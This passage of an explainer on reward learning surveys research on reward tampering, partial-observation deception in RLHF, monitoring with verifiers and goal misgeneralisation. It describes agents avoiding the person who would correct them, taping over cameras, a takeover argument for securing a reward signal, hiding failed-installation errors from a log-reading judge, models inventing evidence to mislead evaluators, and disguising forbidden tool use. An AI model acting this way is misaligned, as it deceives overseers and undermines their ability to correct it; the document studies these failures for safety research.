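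One remedy, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed, is to make the agent judge possible futures by its present reward function. Editing the function then gains the agent nothing directly, because the edited version has no say in the present decision. But this remedy comes in two versions, and they behave very differently:

- An agent that foresees how a new reward function would change its later actions has a reason to protect the present one. In the gridworld it avoids the tiles, but it also avoids the person who would correct it, and it goes on collecting rocks.
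- An agent that plans as if its present reward function will guide all its later actions has no reason to protect or change it. It neither avoids the person nor uses the tiles, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

The result for the second agent requires that its reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends on the state and not on the reward function itself. The first condition could fail if, for example, people can read the reward function and treat the agent differently because of it.

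Another approach treats the person's actions as evidence about the intended reward. Such an agent visits the person as soon as it can to learn which objects are valuable. It has no reason to falsify the evidence, but it may have a reason to collect more by unwelcome means, such as interrogating the person. It may also ignore a genuine correction if the designer gave it a wrong model of how the person's actions relate to the intended reward.

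#### Tampering with the view

In a second gridworld, the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's view of the goal area, and the agent can see only four cells. It can add fake diamonds to its view by visiting certain tiles, as if taping small pictures to its lens. It gets the most reward by filling the view with fakes and walking to the goal area.

When the agent and the reward function share the same observations, an agent that tapes over the lens also blinds itself, which gives it some reason to leave the lens alone. A cleaning robot that sees through its own camera, while a separate ceiling camera supplies the reward, has no such reason. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the incentive to tamper is stronger with separate observations, which is a drawback of the ceiling camera even though designers might prefer it as an independent check.

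They consider two remedies. The first is a reward that depends on the whole history of observations and actions, and is given only while the agent follows a deterministic policy that reliably does the task, if there is one. Like the earlier reward of +1 for each right action, it requires the designer to already know what the agent should do.

The second remedy, from Bill Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's belief about the state. A robot that has taped a picture over the lens still believes the floor is dirty, because its belief takes the tape into account. A robot that has swept dirt under the carpet believes the dirt is still there, so this reward can also deal with a blind spot, provided the robot has information that the camera doesn't capture. However, the reward function has to interpret the robot's belief correctly, and in a neural network the belief is a long list of unlabeled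 numbers. The robot's observations also have to reveal, at least sometimes, whether the task is done.

This analysis concerns the incentives of ideal agents, and Everitt and colleagues leave experimental tests to others. The remedies also don't supply a correct reward, so an agent with no incentive to tamper will still maximise a bad reward if it has one.

### Does the world count, or only the signal?

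Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would consider the possibility that its reward comes from a camera, test it and find it correct. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Two hypotheses explain all the agent's past rewards equally well: the reward is the number on the box (the *distal* hypothesis), or it is the number in front of the camera (the *proximal* hypothesis). Because the box already measures how good the world is, this ambiguity would remain even if the designers knew exactly what they wanted.

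The argument has five premises:

1. An agent above a certain level of competence forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes giving up some reward to gain useful information.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply, for instance by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.
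5. It is able to take control of the process that supplies its reward, against human resistance if necessary.

The first four lead the agent to run the test. The reward matches the number on the paper, because the signal comes from the camera, and this refutes the distal hypothesis. The fifth makes the outcome dangerous. An agent that believes the proximal hypothesis gets the most reward by making sure nothing ever interferes with the number in front of the camera, and Cohen thinks the best way to do that would be to take over the world.

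The second premise depends heavily on how long the agent has to benefit from what it learns. Suppose the cleaning robot gets a new spill each day and earns 7 by cleaning it. It gives a probability of 0.01 to the hypothesis that a picture over the lens would earn 10 a day without effort. If that hypothesis is false, trying it wastes one day and loses 7. If it is true, the robot gains 3 on every day that remains. Over N days the expected gain is

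0.01 × 3N − 0.99 × 7

which is positive when N is at least 232. A robot that stays for a week would try the picture only if it thought the probability was above 0.25. Cohen makes the same point in a written comment: even if the intended interpretation seems a good deal more plausible, a long-lived agent would probably think tampering worth a try if the test is cheap.

#### Objections

Cohen accepts that the third premise fails for some agents. For a program that only plays chess, "I get a reward when I win" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a planet with a computer that simulates chess games, so the program wouldn't spend any effort on the more complex hypothesis. The premise is more plausible for an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers. The second premise isn't inevitable either, and Cohen has designed an agent that violates it. But he expects ordinary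 progress in reinforcement learning to satisfy it unless designers deliberately prevent this.

One interviewer suggested holding up pieces of paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. But the designers would have to send that message through some physical channel, such as a button. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "the number in front of the camera, unless someone presses the button", which fits the new data just as well. This version is slightly more complicated, and Cohen leaves open whether many such steps could make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to take seriously.

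The other interviewer asked why the agent wouldn't just change its own code, which should be easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that people might shut down the altered agent the next day, so an agent that plans for future reward would still have a reason to secure control.

Critics also object that an agent can know where reward comes from without pursuing it. A monk, for example, may know that a drug would feel more rewarding than meditation and still refuse it. Cohen replies that the first premise describes an agent that refines its idea of success from the rewards it receives, and that such an agent's deeper motives don't matter. The conclusion therefore applies only to agents that keep learning what to aim for from reward data. Whether training produces such agents is a separate, empirical question.

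The narrower claim about evidence is harder to dispute. Reward data can't separate the two hypotheses until somebody interferes with the camera, and then the data favour the one the designer didn't intend. Any preference for the intended interpretation has to come from something else, such as the agent's starting assumptions or what it has already learned to value.

### Judging changes by current values

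*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) bases a practical method on the last possibility. The method treats each new experience as a proposed change to the agent, and the agent learns from the experience only if the change looks acceptable by its current values.

The agent first learns from data that contain no reward hacking. From these it trains a reward model, which predicts the reward for each state and action, and a value function, which predicts the return. It then enters the full environment. When it receives a reward that differs noticeably from the prediction, it does the following:

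1. It makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It runs the two resulting policies in a model of the environment.
3. It scores both with its present reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. It keeps the experience if including it doesn't lower the score. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

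If the scores are always within ε of the true intended return, the method guarantees that the agent rejects every experience that would lower the intended return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε, but nothing ensures that ε is small.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots.

| Task | Intended goal | Source of unintended reward |
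|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A cell that pays 5 when the agent moves the box down onto it |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | No penalty for the cell when the supervisor is away |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes | A bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds, not rocks | A switch that makes rocks pay 10 |
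| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | A hidden button that pays 50 if the arm holds still over it |
| Ant | Walk forwards | A simulated sensor fault that rewards hard impacts at speed |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | A simulated sensor fault that rewards running with the front end low |

The experiments compared the new method with the ordinary learning algorithm and with an "Oracle" trained on the intended reward, using ten random seeds for each task. The ordinary algorithm hacked the reward. The new method's final performance was comparable to the Oracle's in all seven tasks, although it never had access to the intended reward. On the three robot tasks, training with the new method took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as with the ordinary algorithm.

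The researchers also checked whether a penalty for departing from a reference policy, as in ORPO, could have achieved the same result in the gridworlds. They looked for a penalty weight under which the Oracle's policy would score higher than both the hacking policy and the cautious policy the agent had before entering the full environment. In Rocks and Diamonds, no such weight existed for any seed. In Absent Supervisor, a suitable weight existed for every seed under some settings and for about half the seeds under others.

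A simpler method, however, achieves much of the same success. When Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the first stage and trained the policy on its predictions, without checking new experiences, the agent matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks. Of the other two, only Absent Supervisor cleanly tests the checking procedure. In that task, nine of the ten seeds without the check ended below the worst Oracle seed, while agents with the check stayed at the Oracle's level.

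In Tomato Watering, the task closest to a tampered camera, the method worked only because the researchers gave it a model of the environment that tracked the real tomatoes, including the ones the bucket disguised. The agent could then compare its two copies by what would really happen under each. A designer whose agent acts in the real world would have to build such a model from sensors that may have the same blind spots. The researchers showed that a learned model could replace the true environment in Box Moving, but left harder cases for future work.

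The method also depends heavily on its first stage of training. In Box Moving, agents that skipped this stage hacked the reward as often as agents trained with the ordinary algorithm, while 300 steps of it were enough for all ten seeds to avoid hacking. But if the agent's initial values are wrong, the method can entrench them. The agent then resembles the one Everitt and colleagues describe, which avoids the person who would correct it.

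The check cannot catch a blind spot that already exists in the first stage. Suppose the cleaning robot first trains in a room with no carpet and learns that a floor with no visible dirt is worth 10. It then moves to a room with a carpet and sweeps the dirt underneath. If its reward model has learned to go by visible dirt, the model predicts the camera's reward correctly, so nothing triggers a comparison, and the robot learns to sweep dirt under the carpet. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, noting that the check will not reject the behavior of the racing boat that circled through the same targets if the agent has already learned to value those targets.

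## What happens when the human judge sees only part of what the agent did?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. People watched videos of its attempts, and their judgements determined its reward. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

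The experiment used the method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied to Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The method, which learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of clips, is now called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, and developers use it widely on language models.

A program that reads a camera bases its reward on the image, but the people watching the robot hand rewarded a grasp they believed had happened. How much an agent gains by misleading a human judge therefore depends on what the judge believes about the things she can't see.

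### What the learning system infers from choices

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens in a model where the agent sees the full state but the human judge sees only part of it.

Consider first a judge who sees everything. Write G(s) for the intended return of a course of events s. Shown s and s′, the judge prefers s with probability

P = σ(β × (G(s) − G(s′)))

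where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) and β measures how consistently the judge picks the better one. With β = 1, a difference of 2 in return leads to the better choice about 88% of the time. The formula also works in reverse, so anyone who knows how often the judge prefers s to s′ can calculate the difference between their returns. Enough comparisons reveal every return up to an added constant, which has no effect on which policy is best.

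Now suppose the judge sees only an observation O(s), such as a video from one angle. She forms a belief B, where B(s | o) is the probability she gives to the course of events s after seeing o. Her choices follow the same formula, but with the expected return under her belief in place of the true return:

(B·G)(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) × G(s)

The standard learning method takes no account of this. It assumes that the judge saw s itself, so it learns the return

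G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

The agent then maximises J_obs(π), the average learned return G_obs under its policy π, while the designer wants it to maximise J(π), the average true return G. Two sequences of events that look the same to the judge have the same learned return, however different they are.

These formulas assume unlimited comparisons, noise-free observations, and a judge who weighs probabilities correctly once she has formed her belief. Lang and colleagues think these assumptions favor the method, and expect the problems to be at least as bad with real people.

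Some failures don't depend on how the judge answers. Lang and colleagues give an example in which no pattern of answers can single out the best plan, just as no reward based on the ceiling camera's pictures could make cleaning the single best plan.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The judge can be wrong in two directions. For each course of events, Lang and colleagues define an *overestimation error* E⁺, the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and an *underestimation error* E⁻, the amount by which it falls short. Each is 0 when the error goes the other way. Averaging both over everything a policy does gives

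J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

A policy can therefore look better in three ways: by being better, by making the judge overestimate it more, or by making her underestimate it less. Two kinds of bad behaviour follow, each defined by comparison with a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation** raises the average overestimation error and also raises J_obs.
- **Overjustification** lowers the average underestimation error but also lowers J, the true return.

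Overjustification is the less obvious of the two, since giving a judge accurate information is usually good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets her adviser for an hour a week. She could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan. If she spends the whole hour proving how much she did, the adviser is better informed but they have no time left to plan.

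Their main theorem covers any policy that is best by J_obs but not by J. Compared with a truly best policy that isn't also best by J_obs, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, state the underlying inequality separately, and it takes two lines to derive. Let D(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π) be the net misjudgement in a policy's favour, π\* a truly best policy, and π a worse policy that looks at least as good:

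J(π) + D(π) ≥ J(π\*) + D(π\*)

D(π) − D(π\*) ≥ J(π\*) − J(π)

So a worse policy can win only if D, the net misjudgement in its favour, rises by at least as much as real value falls. The theorem follows because D is overestimation minus underestimation (E⁺ − E⁻), so it can rise only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

"Deceptive" here describes an effect on the judge, whether or not the agent intends it. A policy can also be deceptive about events the agent didn't cause. In one example, some episodes begin in a bad state, and the policy gives up a later reward to reach a point where the judge can't tell how the episode began. But misjudgement alone doesn't prove that a policy is bad. Lang and colleagues construct cases where the truly best policy looks better than it is, and others where a poor policy looks worse than it is.

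### Hiding a failed installation

In the main example, an agent working in a user's terminal installs drivers for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, the software that lets programs compute on the card. The judge reads only the log. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, and successfully installing CUDA adds another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, and the agent can hide the failure by sending error messages where the system discards them. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r because the user dislikes it.

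If CUDA installs successfully, the log shows it either way. But a log that mentions the drivers and not CUDA fits two stories: the agent stopped after the drivers, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error. Let p_H be the probability the judge gives to the hidden failure. She then values this log at

(1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (1 − 5 − r) = 1 − p_H × (5 + r)

Take r = 1, an even chance that the installation succeeds, and a judge who thinks the two stories equally likely.

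| Plan after installing the drivers | True return (J) | Learned return (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and show any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The agent learns to hide errors. Its plan has a real value 0.5 lower than the best plan, and the human judge overestimates its plan by 1.5 more than the best one, so this is deceptive inflation.

A visible failure leaves a total of 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding stops paying when the judge values the silent log below that, which happens when

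p_H > 5 ÷ (5 + r)

With r = 1, the judge has to be more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure before the agent does better by showing errors than by hiding them. If she minds hidden failures more, this threshold falls, to 50% when r = 5 and 10% when r = 45. The chance that the installation succeeds doesn't affect the threshold, because the two ways of trying CUDA differ only when it fails. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated judge's choices, the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicts.

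#### When suspicion makes things worse

Making judges more suspicious works only if trying CUDA is worthwhile, which requires a chance of success above one third. Suppose the chance is 10%, so the best plan is to stop after the drivers, with a return of 1. A judge who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure values the honest log of that plan at −4.4. Trying CUDA with errors shown has a true return of −2.5 and the same learned return, which is the highest learned return of the three plans. The agent therefore overjustifies, attempting an installation that will probably fail because visible errors show the judge that it hid nothing.

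A less suspicious judge doesn't help either. Stopping and a hidden failure produce the same log, but trying CUDA while hiding errors also has some chance of a visible success, so it always looks better than stopping. When the chance of success is between zero and one third, no value of p_H leads the standard method to the best policy.

In a second example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default log records only errors, so it looks the same whether NumPy installed successfully or the agent never tried. The agent can also request a long log that confirms success, but the user dislikes long logs. A successful NumPy installation scores 5 more than stopping after Python, and a failed one scores 1 less. The long log subtracts 1 if the installation succeeds. The table again uses an even chance of success. It shows learned returns for two judges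 who differ in how likely they think it is that a log with no errors means success.

| Plan after installing Python | True return | Learned return, judge at 10% | Learned return, judge at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install NumPy with the default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The agent produces the long log nobody wants for the distrustful judge, but for the trusting judge it stops without installing NumPy and lets her assume it's installed. It switches between the two at a trust level of 30%. It never chooses the default log, because stopping leaves the same silent log with no risk of a visible error. In the simulations, the agents behaved as predicted except in four cases, where they kept the long log instead of stopping.

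All these errors would disappear if the judge knew the agent's policy. In the CUDA example with an even chance of success, a judge who knew that the agent always tries and always hides errors would treat a silent log as certain failure, so on average she would value the plan at its true return of 3. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for any judge who knows the policy and the environment and reasons perfectly, but they call this unrealistic. The judge would also need a different belief for each policy, so a level of suspicion that suits the agent at the start of training may be wrong by the end.

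### Can the learning system correct for what the judge missed?

Part of the problem is that the learning method assumes the judge saw everything. If the method is instead given what she saw and what she believed, it can search for a return function whose expected values under her belief match her choices. However, several return functions may match equally well.

Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity* and write it as ker B ∩ im Γ. The first set, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the judge's belief, whatever she observes. These changes don't affect her answers. The second set, im Γ, contains the changes a designer could produce by altering the rewards of individual states. The ambiguity consists of the changes that belong to both sets, and unlimited feedback can't reduce it.

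The CUDA example contains an ambiguity of this kind. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. Suppose the judge sees a success and thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent had done so. Both kinds of success are really worth 10. But if the hidden kind were worth 50 and the open kind 0, she would still value the log at

0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 0 = 10

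so her choices would be exactly the same. A system that settled on the second set of values would train the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the judge.

In the NumPy example, other logs resolve the ambiguity. The judge can compare a failed NumPy installation with Python to one without it, which gives the value of having Python and therefore of stopping after installing it. The silent log could come from either stopping there or a quiet success, and the system has the probability of each, so it can also calculate the value of the success.

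#### A test with simulated judges

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of these examples, all with r = 1. They gave the system a simulated judge's exact choice probabilities, and the corrected method also received her exact beliefs. Each entry shows what the agent did after the first installation in all ten training runs.

| Example | Chance of success | Judge's reading of a silent log | Standard method | Corrected method | Best plan |
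|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Shows errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Shows errors | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops | Default log | Default log |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Long log | Default log | Default log |

The standard method failed in all four cases, and the corrected method found the best policy in three. The corrected method failed in the first case because the feedback was ambiguous and fitted returns under which hiding errors is best. The second case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck, so only the two NumPy results follow from the theory.

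The judge's beliefs are also hard to know exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. If there is ambiguity, correcting for the judge's beliefs can make behaviour worse. In one of their examples, some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behaviour than maximising J_obs without the correction.

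#### Beliefs about features

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, rather than having a probability for every possible course of events in a complicated environment, which no real judge has. The judge assigns a strength to each feature she believes is present, and values what she saw by adding up the features' rewards, each weighted by its strength.

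Suppose a judge watches a clip of the hand hovering in front of the ball, is 90% confident that the hand is grasping it, and gives the clip a score of 9. The standard method learns that hovering is worth 9. A system that also had her confidence level would infer that a full grasp is worth 10 and could then reward real grasps, so her mistaken feedback would still provide accurate information about what she wants.

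This approach also covers judges who see everything but don't understand it. A mathematician may see every line of a proof and still be wrong about whether it is correct. The belief model describes her error the same way it describes an error caused by a bad camera angle.

Ambiguity can remain here too. If the judge always believes that a grasped ball has also been lifted, her feedback can't separate the value of grasping from the value of lifting. This matters only if the agent can do one without the other. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the judge's beliefs, across everything she might observe, span all the combinations of features that can occur in the environment.

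Nobody has a list of the features a person uses, so the paper also considers a substitute model with different features. The substitute can replace the true model if it leaves no ambiguity of its own and if a linear map from its features to the judge's agrees with what she believes about each observation. The paper suggests building such a model from a large pretrained network, whose internal representations may already contain suitable features. This work is theoretical, and the proposal still needs an experimental test.

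### People who judge language models

Users of an AI assistant often rate an answer without seeing the web pages or program output behind it. Even when all the evidence is available, limited time restricts how much of it a judge takes in. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using about 150 hours of work by human evaluators.

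The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote programs. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with 3 minutes per answer, and 10 students judged the programs, with 10 minutes per program. The evaluators could reread the passage or run the program on their own test cases, and they earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

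For question answering, the researchers trained with two rewards. One came from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other from users' general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. A pilot study had found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

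| | Answers, specific reward | Answers, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the specific reward, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence and built consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs passed simple tests but failed harder ones, and were less readable. In earlier work, a method of reading a model's internal activity had detected a deliberately planted flaw almost perfectly, but here it did no better than chance.

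This closely resembles deceptive inflation, though Wen and colleagues didn't measure anyone's beliefs about hidden events. The programming result is partly a consequence of the design, since the reward depended only on passing easy tests. But that reward's correlation with the evaluators' judgements was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators. The question-answering results are stronger evidence in this respect, because both rewards came from ordinary human feedback. The models are small and old by current standards, and evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more errors.

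*RLHS* (2025) separates this problem from *misprediction*, where a person judges an interaction before its consequences are known. Someone may read and understand all of a chatbot's advice and approve of it, then find out a month later that following it was a mistake. Showing the judge more of what the agent did wouldn't correct this error.

### Paying a second model to find what the judge missed

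Li and colleagues call the general problem *evaluation-side partial observability*. They address it by adding a monitor rather than by modelling the judge's beliefs. The monitor reads the full record of what the agent did and writes a critique if it finds deception, and a separate model, the *verifier*, checks the critique. The monitor's role here is to change what the agent gains from the judge's limited view. A later section covers how well monitors detect reward hacking in general.

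Each critique gets a score V from the verifier. A correct exposure of deception scores c, a correct report that there was none scores 0, and anything else scores −c. The monitor maximises V, and the agent maximises

R_obs − λV

where R_obs is its reward from the partial view and λ sets the size of the penalty. The monitor learns faster than the agent, so that it can keep up with new ways of hiding things. In the experiments, the researchers ignore negative scores when they set the agent's penalty, so a false accusation that the verifier rejects earns the agent nothing.

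The guarantee depends on the verifier. Suppose some truly best policy involves no deception, and the penalty for deceiving always exceeds the extra misjudgement it causes. With a perfect verifier, the monitor then reports accurately and the agent doesn't deceive in every equilibrium. A correct report on an honest agent should score c higher than a false accusation. An imperfect verifier is therefore good enough if its expected score is always off by less than c ÷ 2 and the penalty still outweighs the gain from deceiving. Even if it scores the correct report too low and the false accusation too high, the correct report still scores higher.

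The experiments used three open models, Gemma-3-4B-IT, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, as agents in three tasks:

- **Role-play.** The agent plays a professional with a hidden motive or a past mistake that only it knows about, and a user asks about it.
- **Question answering.** The agent searches for answers and has access to a forbidden tool that supplies them.
- **Shopping.** The agent buys products that match instructions, and two restricted tools offer shortcuts.

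The researchers first trained agents on task reward alone, then tried to remove the deception this produced. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, the largest model.

| Training | Deception in role-play | Correct answers without the forbidden tool | Successful purchases without restricted tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.0% | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Task reward only | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Added monitor, not trained | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
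| Added monitor, trained | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |

With only the task reward, the agent used the forbidden answer tool in 100.0% of question-answering episodes. In about 5% of these episodes, it also presented the result as an ordinary web search. The trained monitor reduced use of the tool to zero.

Averaged over the three models, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0 percentage points on deception in role-play, 15.3 on question answering and 39.8 on shopping. Most of the gain in shopping came from the two smaller models. For Qwen3-8B, the trained monitor was only 5.4 points better than an untrained one. Training on task reward did not always increase deception; in role-play, it more than halved the rate for Qwen3-8B. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, measured deception in role-play and agreed with human annotators on 93.3% of 480 samples.

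When the researchers tested Qwen3-8B as the verifier, it wrongly rejected 8.8% of critiques and wrongly approved 1.9%. The researchers doubled the larger rate to get an error of 0.176c, well below the limit of 0.5c. Gemma-3-4B-IT's error, calculated the same way, was 0.485c, only just below the limit. But both figures come from average error rates, and the theorem requires a limit on the worst-case error. A verifier with a low average error could still fail consistently on one kind of deception, which would give the agent a reason to learn it.

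The verifier's design made a large difference. It first checks that the behaviour and evidence quoted in a critique appear in the record, then reasons step by step about whether the evidence supports the accusation. Without the first check, it approved half of the critiques it should have rejected, and the agent used the forbidden tool almost every time. The monitor did not need to be as strong as the agent. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct monitored Qwen3-8B, deception in role-play was 5.6% and the other results hardly changed.

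All of this requires the monitor to have a complete record. In these tasks, the judge missed things that were in the log, so a second reader could find them. The people judging the robot hand had only the video, and a monitor with the same video would have lacked the same information.

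## Can an agent learn the wrong goal from a correct reward?

An agent can learn to pursue the wrong goal even when the judge sees everything and scores it correctly. The best-known case of goal misgeneralisation is the coin-collecting agent mentioned earlier. In its video game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid monsters and other obstacles on the way to the coin.

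### A coin that was always at the end

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, each with a coin at the far right. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could still reach. The agent avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, which the researchers first called "objective robustness failure".

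The agent still ran into many coins by accident, which makes its success rate misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may be due only to the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

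Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin moved in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The more often it was moved, the less often the agents skipped it and ran to the end. Moving it in only 2% of training levels cut these failures to about a third of their original rate, and further increases made less difference.

The researchers then examined the original agent's critic, the part that predicts the return during training. It predicted high returns at the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got that far, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. Although both were trained on the same correct rewards for getting the coin, the critic had learned to value reaching the wall and the policy had learned to move right.

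### Why the wrong goal can be easier to learn

An unintended goal that goes together with the reward in training is called a *proxy goal*. It differs from a proxy reward in that the training reward itself is correct. Goal misgeneralisation requires two conditions:

- **Varied training.** The training environments must be diverse enough for the agent's skills to work elsewhere. Otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions and simply fails in new levels.
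- **A proxy goal that comes apart from the reward.** The two must agree closely in training and diverge in the new environment.

Most practical tasks probably meet the first condition, and complex environments contain many proxy goals. Neither condition guarantees failure, since the agent might still learn to go for the coin. The outcome depends on the *inductive biases* of the network and the learning algorithm, which are their tendencies to settle on some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

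Koch and colleagues list several factors that make an agent more likely to learn a proxy goal instead of the intended one. The proxy may be simpler, as "move right" is. It may provide frequent signs of progress when the reward is rare, or be easy to predict when the reward is hard to predict without it. In the last case, a larger network might reduce the problem because it can model the reward better. The researchers compare learning a proxy to human evolution, which selected for descendants but produced people who pursue food, friendship and love.

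In another of their experiments, an agent collected keys and received a reward for each chest it opened. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the difficult part. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It pursued keys for their own sake, as the robot that held its mop forever did with the mop, but unlike the robot's reward, its reward had never included a bonus for them.

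Inductive biases are hard to predict from one task to the next. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite tendency in 108 agents that learned to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. When those agents met new objects, shape generally influenced their choices more than colour did.

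The CoinRun agent could not find out during a level that it was pursuing the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that could. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. It gained reward for a correct sphere, lost reward for a wrong one, and could observe its past rewards. It trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, even as its total reward kept falling. It would have done better by doing nothing, and it could have discovered the right order by exploring.

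### Hidden state in a fully visible world

The sphere-visiting agent had evidence about which kind of episode it was in, but its policy didn't use it. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can need such evidence even when it observes the full state of its environment. When an agent has trained on a limited set of environments, several hypotheses about how the world works may fit everything it has experienced. It can't observe which hypothesis is true, so the true hypothesis is part of the hidden state.

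They model this situation as an *epistemic POMDP*. ("Epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge.) Let D be the training data and P(M | D) the probability, given those data, that the true environment is the MDP M. Each episode works as follows:

1. Chance draws one M from P(M | D).
2. The agent acts in M until the episode ends. It observes the state s of that environment but not M itself, so the full hidden state is the pair (M, s).

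If the initial probabilities are right, a policy's average return in this POMDP equals its expected return in the real environment. The policy with the highest average return is therefore the best one to use after training, even though it may not be the best in any single training environment.

#### A two-environment example

Suppose a cleaning robot has trained only in rooms with dirt by the window. It can vacuum by the window, by the door or in both places, and its reward falls by 3 for each place it vacuums. The designer gives it 10 for removing the dirt, but its rewards would be the same if the 10 were for vacuuming by the window. Under either rule, it gets 7 for vacuuming only by the window, −3 for vacuuming only by the door and 4 for doing both. By Bayes' rule, data that are equally likely under two hypotheses leave their relative probabilities unchanged, so the robot could not learn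 which rule is correct from any number of these episodes.

The robot now enters a room with dirt by the door. It can see the dirt, the window and the door, but not which rule determines the reward. Let p be the probability that the reward is for removing dirt.

| Plan | If the reward is for dirt | If it is for the window | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum by the window | −3 | 7 | 7 − 10p |
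| Vacuum by the door | 7 | −3 | 10p − 3 |
| Vacuum in both places | 4 | 4 | 4 |

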